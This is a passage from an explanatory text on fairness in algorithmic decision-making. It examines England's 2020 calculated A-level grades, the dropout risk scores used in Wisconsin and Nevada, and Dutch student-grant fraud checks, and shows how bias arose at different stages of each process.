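| | Class of 4 | Class of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Past entries over three years | 12 | 90 |
| *H* | 6 | 45 |
| Weight on teachers' grades | 90% | 0% |
| Past students with A or better | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
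| A or better, according to teachers | 2 of 4 | 8 of 30 |
| A or better, as awarded | 2 of 4 | 5 of 30 |
| The student's rank | 2nd | 7th |
| The student's grade | A | B |

In the small class, the blended share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 16.7% = 46.7%, which rounds to two students. Using the model alone would have given the class one A, and the student would again have got a B. A class of 4 at a school with six or fewer past entries would have kept all its teachers' grades.

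Ofqual expected teachers' generosity to raise grades in small classes. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided against it because those students would then have got worse grades than the statistics justified. The decision spared them that reduction, but they still had to compete for university places with students whose teachers' grades had counted.

On 2019 figures, teachers' grades would have counted in full for about 5% of A-level entries and in part for about another 15%. The share varied widely by subject. In mathematics, 9% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full, compared with 72% in Latin. The share of students with an A or better exceeded the national prediction by 0.4 percentage points in mathematics, 17.5 in music and 19.7 in Latin. That prediction already accounts for GCSE results, so stronger students are an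 unlikely explanation, and most of the excess probably came from the small-class rule.

### Ofqual's equality analysis

Ofqual tested for bias twice. Before the summer, it ran the model on 2019 data and found that the social make-up of a school's students had very little effect on the accuracy of the predictions. That test could not cover the teachers' rankings, which didn't exist yet. In August, Ofqual compared students' calculated grades by gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and socio-economic status. Some of these groups are protected by equality law.

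Nobody knew what grades these students would have got in the exams, so Ofqual could not count errors, which a test of equalized odds requires. It instead checked whether the gaps between groups had changed since 2018 and 2019. In 2019, the share of entries with an A or A* was 7.6 percentage points higher for the most advantaged third of students than for the least advantaged third. In the calculated grades of 2020, the gap was 7.3 points. The gap between students who were and weren't eligible for free school meals was 6.7 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020.

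Ofqual also fitted a regression that included all the characteristics and GCSE results. It counted a change from 2019 as important if the standardised effect was at least 0.1, which is a strict threshold. Only one change met it. Boys had been 0.11 of a grade ahead of otherwise similar girls in 2019, and this lead disappeared in 2020. The lead had already shrunk from 0.16 in 2018, so Ofqual attributed the change to an existing trend and concluded that there was no evidence of bias in the process.

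The result is good evidence that the calculated grades did not widen the gaps between these groups much. But a model that starts from each school's past results tends to reproduce past gaps, so it was likely to pass this test whether or not those gaps were fair.

### More top grades at independent schools

When the A-level grades came out, 39.1% were lower than the teachers' grades and 2.2% were higher. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. The Ofqual report that contains the equality analysis also gives results by type of school.

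| Share of entries with A or A* | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (state schools run outside local-authority control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

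Ofqual noted that such changes vary by type of school every year. Independent schools' share of top grades had fallen by 1.9 points in 2019, so part of their rise may have been a recovery. Relative to their starting shares, independent schools and comprehensives both gained roughly a tenth. Colleges, which often teach very large classes, gained almost nothing. These figures are what one would expect if the small-class rule mattered, though they don't isolate its effect.

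Neither the rule nor the model used the type of school. The rule's use of class size was enough to produce the gap, because very small classes are more common in independent schools. As with the advisers in the invented college, the gap arose outside the model's predictions, here from a rule about when to use them.

Ofqual's group comparison could easily miss an extra rise in top grades at independent schools. Ofqual's *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020) reports that socio-economic status was missing for 44% of these schools' A-level entries. The remaining 56% made up about 8% of all entries with a known status. Even if all of them belonged to the most advantaged third, they would be only a quarter of that group. An extra rise of 3 percentage points at independent schools would then have raised the group's share of top grades by about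 0.7 points. For comparison, the gap between girls and boys moved by 0.8 points from 2018 to 2019, when exams were held as normal.

The entries with missing data went into a "not known" group. Over half of them came from colleges and a third from independent schools, so the group combined the schools that gained least with those that gained most. Its share of top grades rose by 0.6 points. The main regression was also limited to the ten most popular subjects, which did not include Latin or music. In those ten subjects, between 8% and 17% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full.

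### Why accuracy did not answer a student's complaint

Ofqual also defended the model's accuracy. When it ran the model on 2019 data, predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. It found that the rate of exactly correct grades was broadly similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. That comparison is reasonable because examiners disagree too, but the test assumed that the rankings were perfect. The within-one-grade measure also treats a prediction as accurate even when the one-grade error would lose a student a university place.

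A model can also produce good results for a cohort while giving grades that no individual has reason to accept. In the subject Ofqual used as its example, students in the top tenth at GCSE had a 36% chance of an A*. Suppose one such student is in a class of 30, at a school that has had no A* and no similar student in three years. The model allocates about a third of an A* to the class, which rounds to none. Even if the student ranks first and the teachers are certain of an A*, the student gets an A at best.

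Across 100 schools like this, about 36 of these students would have earned an A* in the exam. The national adjustment could restore the missing A*s to the total, but it could not identify which students should get them. If one of those students asked why they got only an A, the explanation would be mostly about other people, such as earlier students at the school. An exam candidate can ask for their script to be marked again.

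### Appeals and withdrawal

Students had little chance to object in advance. Ofqual's guidance told schools not to reveal the teachers' grades or rankings before results day, to keep parents and students from pressuring teachers. Ofqual (2020) told heads of schools in a letter that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results days. An appeals process covered specified circumstances, and students could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year.

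Scotland, which had used a similar system, published its results on 4 August, and 124,564 of them were one grade below the teachers' estimates. On 11 August it abandoned the adjustment. The same day, the education secretary announced that students in England would also be able to appeal against a calculated grade using a valid mock exam result. This gave some students a way to submit their own evidence, depending on which mock exams their school had held.

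England's A-level results came out on 13 August. Four days later Ofqual stopped relying on calculated grades alone and gave each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. GCSE results followed on the same terms on 20 August. Lee and colleagues report that the decision reflected continuing concerns about the treatment of high achievers at schools with weak past results and about the use of teachers' grades for very small classes, which were most common in independent schools. Ofqual's finding that gaps between groups were stable did not address either concern.

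### What changed under the teachers' grades

The case for adjusting teachers' grades rested on fairness as well as standards. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and almost all the teachers among them had graded students on how they would do on a good day. Research reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that differences between teacher assessment and exam results are sometimes linked to gender, ethnicity, special needs or first language, though the effects are mostly small and vary by subject. Teachers tend to overpredict disadvantaged students' grades in general, but less so for high attainers. The model would not have removed any such bias from the rankings, because it kept the teachers' order.

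Lee and colleagues compared the gaps between groups under the calculated grades and the final grades. The table gives some of these gaps in percentage points, worked out from their figures.

| Gap between groups | 2019 exams | Calculated grades | Final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A*: girls over boys | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| A or A*: white over Black students | 8.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| C or better: girls over boys | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
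| C or better: white over Black students | 7.6 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

Overall, the calculated grades stayed closer to the earlier pattern than the final grades did. The final grades widened some gaps at the top and narrowed others at grade C, including the gap between more and less advantaged students. Much of this could happen without bias, because grades rose for everyone. When nearly 90% of students have a C or better, there is little room for a gap at that grade, while a rise in A grades from about a quarter of entries to over a third can widen one at the top. No gap in average grades changed by more than 0.07 of a grade. Lee and colleagues concluded that neither set of grades had systematically disadvantaged any of the groups. However, they found signs that about 6,300 GCSE entries by low-attaining students, mostly at independent schools, had received unusually generous grades under every method.

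These comparisons use past exam gaps as the standard, so they can't show whether the teachers' grades corrected a disadvantage that exams had imposed on some group or added a new one.

Awarding the higher grade removed the advantage of small classes, because students in large classes could now keep their teachers' grades too. But it exposed students to differences between schools that the model was meant to remove. Ofqual's interviews had found that schools differed in how much past results influenced their grades. Some gave teachers the past results as a starting point, while others collected teachers' predictions first, then adjusted them towards past results or asked departments to reconsider them. Two equally good students could now receive different grades because one school had been stricter. The calculated grade would help the student at the stricter school only if it was higher than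 the school's grade.

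## Dropout scores in Wisconsin and Nevada: one kind of score, two uses

England's calculated grades replaced an exam that nobody could sit, whereas a dropout score predicts an outcome that is still years away and that the people who read the score are supposed to prevent. If an early-warning system works well, some of its predictions should turn out wrong because students it flagged got help and stayed in school.

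Wisconsin and Nevada have both scored students on how likely they are to finish high school on time. Wisconsin gave its scores to schools, where counselors used them to decide which students to look at first. Nevada uses its scores to divide money among schools.

### Wisconsin's labels

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the state trained models on earlier students whose outcomes it knew, then estimated every middle-school student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, count more than 40 inputs, including test scores, attendance, race, gender, family income and facts about the school. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*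 page, a score of 60 means that 60% of very similar students in earlier years graduated on time.

The state set its threshold at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, which for most students was about 3 points either way. Students were "high risk" if their score plus the margin was still below 78.5, which for most meant a score under about 75.5. Students above about 81.5 were "low risk", and those in between were "moderate risk". The department advised schools to start with the high-risk students but didn't require it, and schools could choose their own thresholds.

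Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether the students later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The table applies these rates to 1,000 students, divided among the three labels in the proportions of a typical year.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
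|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Students labeled high risk were about ten times as likely as those labeled low risk to fail to graduate on time. But only about half of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labeled high risk, and more than a third had been labeled low risk.

Most high-risk students did graduate. In 2023 The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* treated this as a failure, reporting that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar rate but concluded that the system sorts students accurately. A student with a 75% chance of graduating counts as high risk, so most flagged students will graduate even if the scores are perfect.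 Some of those who graduated may also have done so because someone helped them, so not all of them were wrongly flagged.

A false alarm matters more when the label leads to something students would rather avoid. The Markup found that middle schools in Racine had used the scores to pick students for a program that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

### Equal risk, different places in the queue

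Wisconsin wanted the system to help close one of the country's widest racial gaps in graduation rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students.

The scores generally understated students' chances of graduating, but they were closer to the truth for non-white students. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students who in fact graduated 80% of the time, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores closer to 60. A counselor who starts with the lowest score would see the white students first, although the two groups were equally at risk. When help is scarce, this could put non-white students at a disadvantage. Students with disabilities and students from poorer families were at a similar disadvantage.

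Both scores in this example are low enough for a high-risk label, so the order matters only if counselors can't reach everyone on the list. But the same distortion occurs at the threshold, where white students got the label at a lower real risk than non-white students. Perdomo and colleagues did not observe whom counselors saw first, and they leave open whether the system widened any gap. They recommend correcting the scores for each group during training, though a school can also adjust scores it has bought.

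The Markup's finding on race seems to point the other way. It reported that the system's predictions of failure were wrong at significantly greater rates for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Both findings can hold if the error rate is the share of graduates whom the system had flagged. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 students:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 80 |
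| Flagged, and graduated | 240 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and graduated | 540 | 892 |
| Flagged students who did not graduate | 40% | 25% |
| Graduates who had been flagged | 31% | 6% |

Flags are correct more often in group A than in the other group, yet a student who is going to graduate is five times as likely to have been flagged in group A. Similarly, a Black student in Wisconsin who was doing fine could be more likely to get the label, while a Black student who was struggling could wait longer to get help. Which harm was greater depends on what schools did with the label.

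### Did the label help anyone?

To test whether the high-risk label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just either side of a threshold. Comparing all high-risk students with everyone else wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because high-risk students were worse off to begin with. A student who scored 75.4 was labeled high risk and an otherwise nearly identical student who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk. If students just below the threshold graduated more often than those just above it, the label is the likely cause.

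The method fits a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the threshold and measures the gap where the lines meet it. Let *d* be a student's distance from the threshold, and let *H* be 1 for high-risk students and 0 for moderate-risk ones. The model is

graduation = *α* + *τH* + *γd* + *βdH*

The terms in *d* account for students with higher scores graduating more often regardless of the label, with a different slope on each side of the cutoff. The remaining jump, *τ*, is the estimated effect of the label.

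Perdomo and colleagues studied 1,888 students within one point of the threshold, all in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label, compared with low risk, had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

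A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on the graduation rates of high-risk students. The study was too small to establish that. By the usual formula, reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about four times as many students near the threshold.

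The design is also limited in scope, and its estimate doesn't apply to a student with a score of 30, who may have worried counselors most. If a school gave the same help to moderate-risk and high-risk students, or used its own threshold, the estimate would be close to zero however good the help was.

Randomized trials can test whether a school does better with an early-warning system than without one. Perdomo and colleagues summarize two. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and assigned about half the schools to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grade averages. The schools had also struggled to put the systems in place. A second trial followed 41 schools for two years and reached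 similar conclusions. One or two years is a short time to judge a system meant to raise graduation rates, so a later benefit is still possible.

In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that a prediction system in use is a policy intervention and that people should judge it by the decisions and outcomes that follow. Wisconsin's model, for example, ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80, but researchers could not establish from a decade of data that the ranking helped them.

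Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into effective help. If so, a better model would change little, and the remedy would be more tutors or counselors. A developer could then fairly say that the model is not to blame, but a state that pays for an early-warning system to raise graduation rates still needs to know whether the system raises them.

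### Helping schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether a state needs individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 students. Among the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the second's.

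If a program raised any such student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates with either model, because both groups of students have plenty of room to improve. The school-based model is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it suits help that must be given to groups of students, such as smaller classes.

The argument depends on help adding the same number of points in both groups. If a program instead enabled one in ten of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it would add 3.9 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second, so using individual scores would produce about a fifth more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help could also add more in the second group, because its students have better attendance and test scores and so may need only a little help. Nobody has measured whether help adds more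 points in one group than in the other.

Choosing students by school overlooks those who are struggling in successful districts. About 10% of the test students fell outside the school-based model's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Choosing by school works in Wisconsin because the risk is so concentrated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and over two thirds of the students in those five are Black or Hispanic.

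Wisconsin had initially considered a similar approach. The Markup reports that in 2011 the education department asked for $20 million in "Every Child a Graduate" grants for struggling districts. The governor left the grants out of the budget and cut nearly $800 million from school funding. The department began piloting the early-warning system the next year.

### What schools and students were told

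About two thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged on to the system at least once a year, according to Perdomo and colleagues. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that answered said they used the predictions. School leaders told The Markup that they had received little training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said one superintendent. The state's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for subsidized lunches were important inputs. Staff in one district first said their counselors were excited about the scores, but the superintendent had second thoughts after seeing The Markup's findings.

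Students knew even less. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students near Milwaukee, learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them. Newton wrote that the words "high risk" don't motivate struggling students to graduate. Other students told The Markup that the label was stigmatizing. These accounts are good evidence of how students felt about the label once they heard of it, but they don't show how often it changed what a teacher or counselor did.

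A department spokesperson denied that the system was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". This is a reasonable defense of the model, since a graduation prediction has to reflect the schools students attend. But it doesn't address how staff used the labels or the order in which students would get help.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts it was pausing the system and removing the scores. The department wrote in its letter that it was doing so to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and it did not mention accuracy or race. In August 2026 its website still said the scores were unavailable and the department was evaluating the system's future.

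### Nevada puts money on the score

Nevada gives schools a base amount for every student and adds money for certain groups, including students it considers at risk. Until 2022–23, it counted all students eligible for free or reduced-price school meals as at risk. Lieberman (2024) reports in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* that this measure had become less useful because federal rules let many schools offer the meals to all their students. The state expected the measure to soon cover more than 78% of its students.

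In 2023–24 Nevada switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software all its districts use for student records. The score runs from 50 to 150 and combines about 75 factors, from grades and attendance to how often parents log in to the school's website. Each October 1 the state identifies the students with the lowest fifth of scores, and the number of them determines the next year's funding. In the first year the threshold was 72. The state doesn't count students who are also English learners or in special education, because their schools already receive a larger sum for them. Nevada was the first state to put a machine-learning score into its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an evaluation by the research organization WestEd (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025).

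Infinite Campus sells the score to schools as an early-warning tool, much like Wisconsin's. Its chief executive told Lieberman that the company was not qualified to recommend where a state should set the cutoff for funding. Nevada used the company's risk categories anyway. The company has told the state that its predictions are about 95% accurate. About 81% of Nevada's students graduate on time, so a model that predicted this for every student would be about 81% accurate, and the score improves on that. The 95% figure doesn't show whether the score is equally accurate for different groups of students.

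| School year | At-risk measure | Students funded | Total | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | School meals | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | Lowest fifth of scores | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | Lowest fifth of scores | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |
| 2025–26 | Lowest fifth of scores | 50,970 | $168.3 million | $3,301 |

The average sum per student rose almost thirteenfold in the first year, partly because the total nearly tripled and partly because the state counted fewer students. If the state had spread the new total over the old number of students, each would have brought in $728. Officials told Lieberman that $200 is too little to provide a student with any service.

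At these averages, a school received more money if its new count was at least 8% of its old one. Most schools met that threshold. Of the 17 county districts, 14 received more at-risk money in 2023–24, and Churchill, Elko and Humboldt received less. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, went from $51.8 million to $165.3 million, and its share of the total rose from 77% to 84%.

Funding for charter schools under the state's charter authority also rose overall, from $5.1 million to $9.6 million, but the changes varied widely between schools. Democracy Prep's funding rose from $234,000 to $609,000. Mater Academy of Nevada's fell from $470,000 to $141,000, although almost all of its nearly 4,000 students are poor, English learners or both. Only 100 of them had scores in the lowest fifth, and 55 of those already counted in another category. Mater's head told Lieberman she was considering cuts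 to after-school tutoring and subsidized college classes.

The students who lost out were mainly poor students who the model predicts will graduate. One way to count poor students is direct certification, which automatically gives free or reduced-price meals to children whose families receive certain public benefits. The state's Commission on School Funding (2025) noted that 36% of these students had scores in the lowest fifth. The other 64% bring their schools no at-risk money. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, a 2026 article by an advocacy group, describes a homeless student who doesn't qualify and whose principal had worked hard to keep the student on track.

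### Who has a low score, and what the money buys

Tanner and colleagues found large differences between groups in 2023–24. The lowest-scoring fifth of students included 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of white students and 4% of Asian students. It included 24% of boys and 17% of girls. Students with low scores also did much worse on tests. On the state's English test, 60% of them were at the lowest level, compared with 26% of other students.

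The score therefore fails statistical parity by a wide margin, but schools receive money for students with low scores, so the high rate of low scores among Black students is not a disadvantage in itself. Equal opportunity, which here means comparing the rate of missed students across groups, is a more useful test. Tanner and colleagues did not test the score's accuracy and say that their conclusions about targeting assume the score is accurate.

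Without such a test, complaints about the score are hard to settle. Some school leaders believe it rates girls lower than boys with comparable records. The lower share of girls in the lowest fifth doesn't refute this, because girls may have better records overall. In 2024 the company was considering dropping race and gender from the inputs. It also acknowledged that predictions are weaker for young children, who have shorter records. The head of one charter school told Lieberman that most of its at-risk money came from elementary students, and he doubted they were really the ones at risk.

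The money doesn't have to reach the students who bring it in. *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* (Brown and Tonking, 2026) lists the uses state law allows, including free preschool, summer classes, reading centers, staff training and hiring incentives. A fairness test of the whole service would have to trace the money to those programs and check which students benefited. Nobody has yet done this for the at-risk money, and Tanner and colleagues say it was outside the scope of their work.

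They did evaluate a different kind of support, which Nevada gives to schools with its lowest rating, one star. Using the same design as Perdomo and colleagues, they compared schools just below and just above the one-star threshold. In Clark County, the rating and the help that came with it raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations and English scores by 0.29. Students with low dropout scores gained less, 0.20 in mathematics and 0.08 in English, and the English gain could easily be due to chance. Across the state, only the English gain was statistically significant, at a lenient 10% level. These results are some evidence for helping whole schools, but the students at greatest risk did not benefit most.

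### A list that changes every year

Almost half the students on Nevada's list are replaced each year. Tanner and colleagues compared the counts of October 2022 and October 2023. Of the 63,047 students in the first count, 29,408 (47%) were missing from the second, and 27,154 new students had joined. Some had left Nevada's public schools or moved to another funding category, but the largest group, 16,984 students, no longer had a low enough score. If the state had used direct certification, 28% of the students would have left the list and 24% would have joined.

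This much change doesn't mean that the score is poor. Among students who stayed in public schools and in the same funding category, about two thirds remained in the lowest fifth. If scores followed a bell curve, even a high year-to-year correlation of about 0.8 would produce roughly that result, because many students score close to any threshold and small changes move them across it.

A list that changes is useful to a counselor because it reflects how students are doing now, but it causes problems for a school budget. The statewide count fell by under 4% between the two years, but Washoe County's fell by 36%, and its at-risk funding dropped from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. Its count then seems to have recovered to about 4,500 students, judging by Brown and Tonking's figures. A district can't easily hire and dismiss reading teachers to match such changes. The money also arrives a year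 late. One charter leader told the commission that only three of his 800 students had qualified, and all three had already graduated.

David Knight, a specialist in education finance, told Lieberman that the state should have reduced the money gradually as scores rise. As it is, a student at the threshold of 72 brings in over $3,000, while a student one point higher brings in nothing. A sliding scale would soften this drop, but the state would still have to decide how much money to give for each score, and Knight said no research exists on that.

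### Losing money when students improve

Educate Nevada Now complains that when extra help raises a student's score above the threshold, the school loses the money that paid for the help. The group points to the nearly 17,000 students whose scores took them off the list. But those students can't be evidence that the money worked, because the first money under the new score reached schools in 2023–24, only weeks before the second count. Many of them probably left the list for other reasons, including ordinary variation in the score.

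The incentive is still bad, because a school that moves a student just above the threshold can lose about $3,300 the next year, and it can gain as much when a student falls below it. The threshold is also relative, so a fifth of students will always be below it, even if every student in Nevada becomes more likely to graduate. Wisconsin's threshold was fixed at 78.5, so fewer students would have been high risk if their chances had improved.

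The group also blames the scoring formula for the fall in funding in 2025–26, when it says Clark County alone lost $36 million. But the number of students in the lowest fifth hardly changed. It was 94,673 for 2024–25 and, by Brown and Tonking's count, 95,477 for 2025–26. The share of those students who brought in at-risk money fell from 64% to 53%, because more of them also counted as English learners or special education students.

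Brown and Tonking model changing the rule behind this to "stacking", which nearly all states with this kind of funding use. A school would then receive money for every category a student falls into, and Nevada would pay the at-risk sum for 95,477 students instead of 50,970. Full stacking would cost $202.4 million more a year across all categories. If the state kept its total at-risk spending the same, the sum for each at-risk student would fall from $3,301 to $1,762.

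Other proposals aim to steady the counts. Using the average of the last two years' counts would have raised the 2025–26 total to $184.5 million, but it would have raised Clark County's count by 12% and lowered Washoe's by 15%. Using the higher of the latest count and the average would have raised the total to $187.3 million and would not have reduced any district's count. Both options would make budgets more predictable without changing how students qualify.

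Educate Nevada Now wants to replace the score with direct certification, so that poor students would keep their funding when their grades improve. It estimates that 90,000 to 100,000 students would qualify, while the commission has estimated that about 140,000 students are directly certified. Divided among 140,000 students, the 2025–26 funding would be about $1,200 each. The state would again be giving less money per student to more students, including many who would graduate without it.

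In 2025 the legislature told the commission to review the at-risk definition. The commission backed stacking in principle in February 2026. Its slides from May, *Bill Draft Request* (Commission on School Funding, 2026), list both stacking and the lowest-fifth rule as possible topics for the one bill it may request. *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that officials were still proposing changes to the wider funding formula in November, to steady funding for districts that are losing students.

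## Checks on Dutch student grants, audited stage by stage

In the Netherlands, a high risk score could lead to a home visit from an inspector, whereas Wisconsin's high-risk label was meant to get a student help and a low score in Nevada gets a school money. Dutch students who live away from their parents get a grant about €2,000 a year larger than those who live at home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some students claim the larger grant by registering at an address where they don't live. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), looked for these students by scoring everyone who received the larger grant and having staff choose whom to visit.

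DUO held no data on ethnicity, but its checks fell far more heavily on students with a migration background. Auditors later measured this disparity at each stage, so the case is unusually good for comparing the results of testing the model with those of testing the service.

### From a score to a home visit

DUO's predecessor and municipal investigators began developing the score in 2009. DUO later commissioned a report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. The report traces the criteria to experience, common sense and manual searches for suspicious patterns, such as two families registering their children at each other's addresses. In 2010 DUO set the weights using 934 students, but no record survives of how it chose them.

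The score came from fixed rules and involved no machine learning:

score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃)

- *R*₁ depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities.
- *R*₂ depended on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Younger students and those who lived closer got higher values.
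- *R*₃ depended on how long the student had lived away from home and on discrepancies between the ages in DUO's records and in the population register.

Scores ran from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counted as high risk. If *R*₂ and *R*₃ added up to 60 for each of two students, the one at a research university scored 48 and the one in basic vocational education scored 72, so only the vocational student counted as high risk. Students whose distance to their parents was unknown went into a separate category.

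Staff then worked through a list for each region, roughly from the highest score down. The list showed each student's name, address and date of birth. Staff skipped couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had exempted student houses after checking 366 residents in Groningen in 2013, because it found little misuse there and the checks were difficult in practice and in law. Under the instructions, staff were to pick out students registered near their parents, among others, and could move a young student living with relatives up the list.

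Outside contractors made the home visits, and DUO decided whether the student had misused the grant. Students could appeal, but according to Erasmus Magazine, DUO had to show only that misuse was probable, while a student needed hard evidence to refute it.

### The skew at each stage

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses figures from Statistics Netherlands to follow the students who received the grant in 2014 and 2019 through the process. It counts students as having a migration background if they or a parent were born abroad. The table gives the share with a non-European background at each stage.

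| Stage | Students, 2014 | Non-European background | Students, 2019 | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 50,230 | 39% |
| High-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 14,850 | 37.7% |
| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% | 740 | 69.1% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 330 | 75.8% |
| Appealed | 1,290 | 85.2% | 280 | 79.3% |

(The 39% is worked out from the other figures. The appeals cover the whole calendar year, including students who began receiving the grant after the count of recipients.)

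In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be scored as high risk. Two of the score's criteria, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies for origin. In the two lower levels of vocational education, 63% of grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13% at research universities. Among recipients who lived within a kilometer of their parents but in a different postcode, more than 40% had such a background, compared with 11% of those who lived over 50 kilometers away. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average, but it did not cancel the effect of the other two criteria.

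The same students were 6.2 times as likely to receive a visit. This figure combines the effects of the score and the staff's choices, so the staff's choices roughly tripled the skew. If staff had drawn names at random from the score's highest risk category, about 43.5% of the visits would have gone to students with a non-European background, their share of that category. The actual share was 63.2%.

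Even among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Part of this gap may come from the score, because "high risk" covers scores from 60 to 180 and staff started with the highest. But the instructions probably mattered too, since they told staff to look for a factor already included in the score. Algorithm Audit found that students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average score and 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

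Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the skew, though it did not investigate how the skew arose. It suggested that the exemption for student houses could have contributed. Other evidence suggests that the names on the list influenced selection. According to Erasmus Magazine, the accounting firm PwC found that DUO already knew in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". DUO did not change the model or investigate further.

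The skew also affected students who had done nothing wrong. Those with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse.

Algorithm Audit found no bias at the appeal stage. DUO upheld appeals equally often whatever the student's origin, and the group's share of appeals was close to its share of misuse findings, so there is no sign that the group was less able to use the procedure. But treating appeals equally does not correct an earlier skew. If 863 of 1,000 misuse findings concern one group and appeals overturn a quarter of the findings in every group, that group still accounts for 86.3% of the remaining findings.

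### What a test of the score would have caught

A test of statistical parity, which suits a service that may end in a sanction, would have revealed the skew in the 2014 scores. Breaking the scores down by criterion shows that education and distance caused the gap, so the test would also have suggested a remedy. DUO could have run the test in the first year if it had asked for the data.

Testing only the score would have missed most of the skew in the visits. A developer who saw the factor of 2.0 might have removed distance from the score and declared the problem fixed, while staff went on selecting students who lived near their parents, as instructed.

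By 2019 most recipients were vocational students, because the government had ended basic grants for new students in higher education in 2015. The score would have passed the test that year, since students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. But they were 3.6 times as likely to receive a visit.

Another reason for the pass was that the test included students without a usable score. Many students born outside Europe were in the "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Without that category, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that 48% of students with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among high-risk students, but migrants without a usable score offset this in the average.

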